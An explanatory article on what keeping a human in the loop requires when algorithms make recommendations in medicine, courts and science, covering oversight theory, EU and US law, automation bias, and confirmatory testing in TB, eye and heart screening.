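# Keeping humans in the loop: what the phrase requires in medicine, courts and science when algorithms make recommendations

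## What a human in the loop is and what the person is there to do

A human in the loop is a person who must act on each case before an algorithm's output takes effect. Hospitals, courts and laboratories use software that produces algorithmic recommendations, which are scores, labels, rankings, drafts or proposals sent to the person who formally makes the decision. That person, the reviewer, can accept, change or reject the recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is called an override. Lawmakers and professional bodies often treat the reviewer's presence as the safeguard against a wrong recommendation. Whether this safeguard works depends a good deal on what the reviewer is there to do and whether they have the means to do it.

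In medicine, for example, a program marks a breast scan as probable cancer, and a radiologist must decide whether to call the patient back. In court, a risk score (a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court) puts someone in the high-risk group, and a judge must decide whether to release them. In science, a model proposes a molecule as a possible antibiotic, and a chemist must decide whether it is worth making.

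In each of these cases, the person could step in at different points. The radiologist might read the scan and write down a finding before seeing the program's mark, or might see both together and then confirm or remove the mark. An appeal court reviews the judge's decision afterwards, when the defendant may already be in jail. The chemist can wait for an experiment, which may show that the molecule does nothing, whatever the model predicted.

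### In, on and out of the loop

The loop was originally a control loop, in which sensors report a machine's state to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors pick up the result. Between about 1955 and 1970, engineers began to model the whole loop with the human operator included, according to Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including "supervisory control", in which a computer runs the machine while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over.

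The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" became familiar through the argument over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on such weapons, classified robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive used different terms for much the same distinction. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched "on the loop" to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

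The scheme also applies to ordinary decisions. If a radiologist must sign every report before it leaves the hospital, the radiologist is in the loop. If the program sends out normal results automatically while a radiologist monitors the stream and can stop it, the radiologist is on the loop. If results go straight to patients with nobody watching, the human is out of the loop.

In practice, it can be hard to say whether a human is in the loop. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, has an operator who certifies each target. But the military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that the operator really has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price,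 2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, instead counts anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, effective or not, because the law regularly puts people in that position without checking that they can do the job.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor. A robot's instructions travel back to the place its sensors are measuring, but a diagnosis or a criminal sentence does not routinely return to the many sources that fed it, so there is no loop. Worse, being "kept in the loop" ordinarily means only being informed. They are right that the phrase blurs being informed with being in control, but it is in common use, and the practical remedy is to ask in each case what the person can change.

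Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three kinds of human involvement. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process finish or halt it. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work and then gives the person one real choice, and the person's answer is the output. In "involved interaction", the person's answers repeatedly redirect the work. Their example is a route planner, which might offer one route to accept or refuse, several to choose from, or a back-and-forth about when to leave and where to stop. They see the most potential for safety in involved interaction, but the more the work passes between person and machine, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the result.

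### The roles a person can play

People at the same point in a decision process can be there for different reasons. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine purposes a policymaker might want a human in the loop to serve, and one person often serves several at once.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, fit a general result to an unusual case, or counter bias | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions for a patient who refuses blood |
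| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person as more than a data record | A human keeps a central part in sentencing even if a score predicts better |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | A physician has the final say over software that only informs |
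| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | A sign-off that nobody examines |
| Friction | To slow the process down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | An automated truck keeps a driver |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

Most people expect the human to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud, and for a time the system accused people and began to garnish their wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases that a human had reviewed. Reviewers therefore still let many wrong accusations through. The gap between the figures suggests that they helped, but it doesn't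 measure their effect exactly because the figures come from different cases.

The roles have different requirements. Someone correcting errors must be able to change the result. Someone justifying the result needs to understand how it came about but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. Someone there to take the blame needs neither. A procedure can therefore serve one purpose well and be useless for another. A clerk who can explain a refused benefit but not reverse it gives the applicant a reason without correcting the mistake. A compulsory one-day wait before a decision takes effect adds friction but corrects nothing unless somebody uses the day to look at the file. An anonymous second reading of a scan may catch a missed tumour but does nothing for a patient who wants to be heard. For the molecule, the question of dignity hardly arises, and a good experiment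 does nearly everything people want from the human.

Problems arise when a person is said to fill one role but actually fills another. Crootof and colleagues suspect that professions often defend their jobs (the warm body role) by arguing that only they can catch the machine's mistakes. That may be true, but a better algorithm could also improve accuracy, and the argument tends to hide that option. The accountability role is open to a worse abuse, in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not really influence. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined the term "liability sponge" for such a person. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than one second before impact, leaving a human formally in control when it was too late for anyone to steer the car to safety.

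### Meaningful human control

In the weapons debate, dissatisfaction with merely having a human in the loop led to a stronger demand. The campaign group Article 36 stated the principle that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account, beginning with why a person's presence is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks both the information and the options needed to control anything. Even a person whose action does change the outcome may misjudge what the system can do.

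Their account sets two necessary conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact if the belief would have been different had the fact been different. In the same way, a system's behaviour should change when the morally relevant facts change, or when the reasons of the people it serves change. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies well. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

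The "tracing" condition requires that a system's behaviour trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the same way, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what it can do, nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

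This account does not require a human at the moment of action, since careful design and deployment can be enough. Control also doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable for that reason. The account also leaves open whose reasons count. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that in medicine the patient's reasons count along with the clinician's, so a system that leaves no room for what patients report about their own condition weakens control even if doctors are content with it. The field has no settled definition. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023) found tracing in 17 of the publications it analysed and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.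 The definitions share the requirement that the person who decides individual cases be able to understand the outcome, change it and answer for it, not just formally approve it.

A second set of conditions applies to that person directly. The European Union's AI Act requires "effective" human oversight of high-risk systems, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when oversight deserves the adjective. They name four conditions:

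- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risks and what an intervention would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
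- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to do harm.

They hold that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

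### A doctor approves a flagged scan

Both conditions apply to the radiologist who sees the program's mark, agrees with it and signs. Tracking depends first on whether the program responds to signs of disease or to something incidental, such as a feature of the scanner used at a clinic with many cancer patients. It also depends on whether the process as a whole would change course for a frail patient who does not want further treatment. The program alone probably would not, but the doctor might if the clinic allows for that conversation. Tracing fails, as it does between the programmer and the commander, if the developer knows that the program does badly on some group of patients but leaves its use to the hospital, while the radiologist is willing to answer for the report but has never heard of the weakness.

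The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues cover other aspects of the radiologist's role. The radiologist has causal power if removing the mark changes what happens next. If the recall letter has already gone out, removing the mark is a pseudo-option. Epistemic access requires the images, the patient's history and some idea of how often the program errs. Self-control may decline over hours of reading normal scans. Hospital rules can affect intentions, since requiring a written explanation for every override, but none for agreement, gives staff a reason to agree.

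The two accounts can disagree. An alert, well-informed radiologist may oversee a bad program effectively, case by case, while the program still tracks the wrong thing. Oversight can also be divided among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that flags bleeding on head scans. The radiologist or emergency clinician judges the single scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for "drift", a change in the program's performance over time that nobody could see from one patient.

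Automation bias threatens human oversight as a whole. It is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments with clinicians have measured how strong this bias is. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a program is nearly always right, it is rational to pay attention to other things, so laziness is a poor explanation. People also become careless after a long run without bad consequences. The advice can affect what a person notices, too. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score becomes more alert to facts that fit it. People also make the opposite error, overriding correct advice because they trust themselves too much.

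### Telling whether the person helps

To find out whether a reviewer improves decisions, one has to count both missed cases and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Suppose a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent each screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. It flags 9 of the 10 people with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Adjusting the program to catch more cancers usually lowers its specificity, because it also flags more healthy people.

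If a radiologist reviews the 108 flagged scans and dismisses 60 of the false alarms along with one of the real cancers, specificity rises to 96 per cent and sensitivity falls to 80 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs missing a cancer against avoiding 60 needless recalls. The radiologist cannot find the tenth cancer, because the program never flagged it and the procedure shows them only flagged scans.

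Evaluating such an arrangement requires measuring how well the human performs alone, how well the algorithm performs alone, and how well the two perform together. In the example, measuring the human alone would mean having the reviewer read all 1,000 scans without the marks. Comparing the pair with the human alone shows whether the advice helps the reviewer, and comparing it with the algorithm alone shows whether the reviewer adds anything to the program. A study that reports only the first comparison can make the arrangement look successful when the program would have done better alone. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only for a pair that outperforms both the human and the algorithm alone. They treat synergy as the most demanding of three standards for oversight, above detecting the system's errors and taking over when it fails.

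Humans and AI working together seem rarely to outperform the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which the combinations did significantly worse than that on average. They did better on tasks that involved creating something and worse on tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two lowered performance when the AI outperformed the humans and raised it when it did not. An average over such varied tasks cannot show what would happen in any one clinic or court. It does suggest that as programs improve, adding a human reviewer may start to make decisions less accurate. A hospital that found this would have to change how its radiologists work with the program or keep them for some purpose other than correcting it.

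## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The law often requires a person to take part in a decision, so a hospital may not be free to drop the reviewer even if its program would do better alone. The reviewer's duties vary a good deal from one law to another. Some laws only forbid leaving the decision to a machine, while others list what the reviewer must be able to do or reserve a particular decision for a licensed clinician. Hardly any set a standard for how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer must catch.

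### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made by machines alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical case. The article allows exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented or a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

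Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every result. Europe's data protection authorities ruled out "fabricating human involvement" in this way, in guidelines that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator likewise advised that a decision does not fall outside the article just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it, as Green (2022) records in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

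The Dutch document, a draft for public consultation, gives more concrete examples of what a person can add. An algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, a mistake a person would quickly recognise. It may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant has a protected address. A warehouse system may label an employee an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. To catch such errors, reviewers need information that the algorithm lacks, or a way to get it, such as permission to contact the person affected. If they aren't free to judge what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

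In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would otherwise have owed her no explanation.

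After SCHUFA, showing that a person made the final decision is no longer enough. It also matters how much that person relied on the score. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, so lawyers could argue either way about a lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of twenty.

The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the Act also relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person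 and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British company whose reviewers only click "approve" can therefore continue in most cases, provided it offers these safeguards.

Regulators have few ways to tell a real review from a token one. Green notes that the European and British guidance both treat constant agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the process is really automated. This test is weak when the algorithm is accurate. If it is right in 98 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98 times and one who never looked would agree 100 times.

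The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on a set of amendments, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had yet to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### The five abilities in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by describing what a reviewer must be able to do. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic programs and some tools for judges. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would normally include the model that proposes a molecule. Article 14 places duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, and Article 26 on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

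Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

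Human reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A radiologist, for instance, would need to know that a program performs worse on dense breast tissue, and to have some way of noticing that it had begun to flag twice as many scans as the month before.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still have it. Studies that Green reviews found that it persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't reduce the number of scans a hospital gives each radiologist to read in an hour.

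The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A score of 80 might mean an 80 per cent chance of cancer, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than 80 per cent of the others. In a screening programme where few people have cancer, a scan with the second kind of score is still very unlikely to show cancer.

Reviewers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The power to stop the system matters most for a person on the loop, while a radiologist who must sign each report relies mainly on the power to override.

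Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so the waiver could remove the second check where people most need it.

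The system must make all five abilities possible, but whether anybody uses them depends on the deployer. Under *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's page, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. If a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

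Authority roughly matches what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and competence and training roughly match epistemic access. Their condition of self-control, which fatigue and dull work undermine, has no clear counterpart unless "support" covers it. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital could assign the reviews to a well-trained radiologist with full authority and still allow too little time for each scan. An inspector might find this in the logs if the system records how long each review took. But the article sets no minimum review time and no error rate that would count as a failure.

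### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | A tool that helps judges research facts and law | 2 December 2027 |
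| Products, or their safety components, under the product laws in Annex I | A medical device that marks suspected tumours | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | A scan program sold since 2025 | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | A welfare agency's scoring tool | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for older systems, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A scan program first sold in early 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

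The regulation also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products where existing product law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the device's manufacturer had fewer duties. A separate duty on "AI literacy" is now weaker. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

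The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Manufacturers therefore still have no finished standard that defines effective oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves those demands in place.

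Hospitals could use the extra time to prepare. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a survey in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Writing when the deadline was still August 2026, they advised hospitals to start training at once, because clinicians cannot override a system sensibly if they do not know how it fails.

### Advice that a clinician can check

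In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether a human can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision-support software only if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The program that marks breast scans is therefore a device no matter how well the radiologist can check it, while one that suggests a drug from a patient's written record may be exempt.

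The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has explained what independent review requires. The developer should describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations, how well it performed in testing and what its limits are. The clinician should also be able to see when information about the patient is missing. The agency added in its 2022 guidance that software for urgent decisions would not qualify, because the clinician would have no time for such a review.

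FDA guidance issued in January 2026 relaxed one of the conditions. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of options rather than one specific answer. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible when only one treatment is reasonable, since listing worse ones would not help. But the clinician then sees no alternatives on the screen to compare with the recommendation, so more depends on the explanation.

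The law may rely too heavily on explanations. In several of the experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and some led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The American exemption depends on whether a clinician *can* review the basis for the software's advice, so the software stays exempt even if busy doctors seldom do.

### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

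Health insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, so the law requires human review only where a mistake would leave a patient without care.

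This is more specific than anything in Article 14, because it names what the reviewer has to consider. A case at the insurer Cigna shows why legislators might want that. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and procedures that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, that it sped up payment, and that it applied to inexpensive procedures patients had already received.

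The average time per claim is far too short for anyone to have read the files, though it does not show how long any one doctor spent on any one claim. Signing the batches gave the company a doctor's name on every denial. SB 1120 covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so a company could not avoid it by calling its tool simple. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a patient who receives a denial letter cannot tell whether the doctor opened the file.

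A Medicare pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, has prompted a similar argument. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and its traditional version had seldom required approval before treatment. In the pilot, private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for certain services that officials consider prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Doctors' groups and members of Congress complained that this rewards denials and will delay care. The agency that runs Medicare replied that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision whenever a company recommends against payment.

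The reply addresses who decides but not the complaint about money. A clinician whose employer earns more from each refusal may have reason to go along with the software, and so may lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The Dutch authority gives a comparable example. A firm that assesses claims for insurers tells both its algorithm's designers and its human reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. A person reviews every claim, but under the same pressure as the designers.

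### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

To examine whether rules of this kind can work, Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other official documents from around the world about human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *Loomis*, allowed risk scores at sentencing on condition that judges keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree, must understand the algorithm and must weigh all the other relevant information.

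Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many correct as actually were. People also tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so letting them disagree can make decisions worse. The deeper difficulty, Green argues, is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

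The second objection is that the reviewer's presence makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a man based on a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy a system that failed so often, and the people who had chosen it could point to the officers as the safeguard.

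Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since no reviewer can fix a system that violates people's rights even when it is accurate. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely decide by itself when the decision requires little discretion. If the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should still decide, using the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

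An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to produce evidence that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring after it is introduced. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Existing models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and federal rulemaking, in which agencies have to publish proposed regulations and respond to comments.

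Green's scheme would shift the burden of proof. At present an agency can usually adopt an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and critics must then show that the checking fails. Under the scheme, the agency would have to show that the checking works. That seems right for any reviewer whose job is to correct errors, because whether the reviewer corrects them can be tested, and the agency is in the best position to run the test. The public vote is the weaker part of the proposal. A council can decide whether its police should use facial recognition, but it is less well placed to judge an experiment on how caseworkers respond to a score.

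There are also good reasons to keep individual review, and Green does not propose abolishing it. The evidence against reviewers is strong, but there are exceptions. One evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong far less often when a human had reviewed them, though still very often. Green accepts that better procedures may help, such as asking people to record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that training and design could remove the problem entirely.

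Individual review can also deal with facts that nobody foresaw when the agency approved the system. Even if a trial shows that an algorithm does well on average, an applicant with a misplaced comma or a protected address may still need somebody to look at the file. An experiment on prediction errors also would not measure whether the reviewer heard the applicant's side or gave reasons. An agency could address both concerns by testing its reviewers before it adopts the algorithm, and by guaranteeing that anyone who contests a result gets a reviewer with the time and authority to reverse it.

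## Confirming an AI diagnosis with a further test

When a program flags a possible disease, a clinic can often check the result with a different kind of test. The program's output then determines only who gets this confirmatory test, and treatment waits for the result. This avoids much of the trouble with reviewers who defer to software, because a laboratory test for bacteria gives the same result whatever score the program gave the X-ray. The nurse or doctor in the loop also has less to judge. They order the test, read the result and act on it.

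### Tuberculosis: an X-ray, then a sputum test

Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has allowed screening programmes to use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) in people aged 15 and over. WHO calls the recommendation conditional and the evidence for it low-certainty. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the software gives each image an abnormality score, and the programme chooses the score above which people have further tests. In June 2025 WHO approved six products and repeated that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

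An X-ray shows shadows that TB may have caused, but an old scar or another lung disease can look similar. The confirmatory test checks for the bacterium itself. WHO counts a case as bacteriologically confirmed if a specimen is positive under the microscope, in a culture or on a rapid molecular test, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuberculosis screening programme in Uganda that followed this pathway. Staff set up tents near health centres, markets and transit hubs and X-rayed 52,835 people, whether or not they had symptoms. Software scored each image from 0 to 1. Staff asked people above the threshold for sputum, and a local laboratory tested it with a molecular test called Xpert Ultra without seeing the X-ray result. Of the 7,219 people with a valid result, 382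 (5.3 per cent) tested positive. Even among people who scored 0.9 or more, fewer than one in four did. If the programme had treated these people on their scores alone, most would have taken months of drugs with no bacteriological evidence of the disease.

### Diabetic eye disease: a photograph, then an eye examination

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices. At an ordinary diabetes clinic, a program can grade a photograph of the retina and refer suspicious cases to an eye specialist. The American Diabetes Association (2025) accepts photography for screening, but says it should come with timely access to a "comprehensive dilated eye examination", in which the specialist widens the pupil with drops to see more of the retina.

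In 2018, one such program, IDx-DR, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI approved by the FDA. In its main trial it had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. "Autonomous" means that no doctor interprets the photograph on the spot. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the program still only identifies people who need a specialist and does not give a final diagnosis.

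Many patients referred after AI screening never see the specialist. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies, in which between 35.5 and 89.1 per cent of referred patients attended the follow-up appointment. If a program detects 87 per cent of people with the disease and 64 per cent of those detected attend, the specialist sees only 56 per cent of people with the disease.

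Attendance was lower still without the AI. In ACCESS, an American randomised trial with young diabetics, 16 of the 25 patients whom the program referred went to the specialist, compared with 18 of 83 in the group that received a routine referral. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect, because its patients had just learned that something might be wrong, while most of the others had no reason to worry. A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of speed. An AI program graded everyone's photographs, but half of the patients with suspected disease heard at once and the rest three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5 per cent in the first group and 39.6 per cent in the second. A prompt result seems to help, though nearly half of the patients who got one still did not go.

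### Heart disease: a stethoscope, then an ultrasound scan

An AI stethoscope records heart sounds, and in some models the heart's electrical signals, for software to analyse. If the software flags valve disease, the next step is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the valves moving.

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) compared the device with ordinary practice in 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Their doctors listened with a conventional stethoscope, and study coordinators then made a recording for the AI. The researchers checked both results against echocardiograms and an annotation of audible murmurs. The AI had higher sensitivity than the doctors (92.3 per cent compared with 46.2 per cent) but lower specificity (86.9 per cent compared with 95.6 per cent).

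The sensitivities rest on very few patients. The AI found 12 previously undiagnosed cases and the doctors found 6, which is consistent with a total of 13 cases. If the other 344 patients all counted as healthy, the AI raised about 45 false alarms and the doctors about 15. An echocardiogram can identify the false alarms, so the extra ones may be worth accepting for six more diagnoses. Software can also do much worse. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* cites an evaluation in which murmur-analysis software from Eko, a Californian company, had a sensitivity of 39 per cent and a specificity of 82 per cent for valve disease.

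A much larger trial, TRICORDER, tested whether giving British general practices Eko's stethoscopes would lead to more diagnoses of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and 109 to carry on as usual. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, doctors used the device on 12,725 patients with symptoms such as breathlessness. Patients it flagged as high-risk for heart failure had a blood test for a hormone that rises in the disease, and a heart scan. Two-thirds of those flagged turned out not to have the disease.

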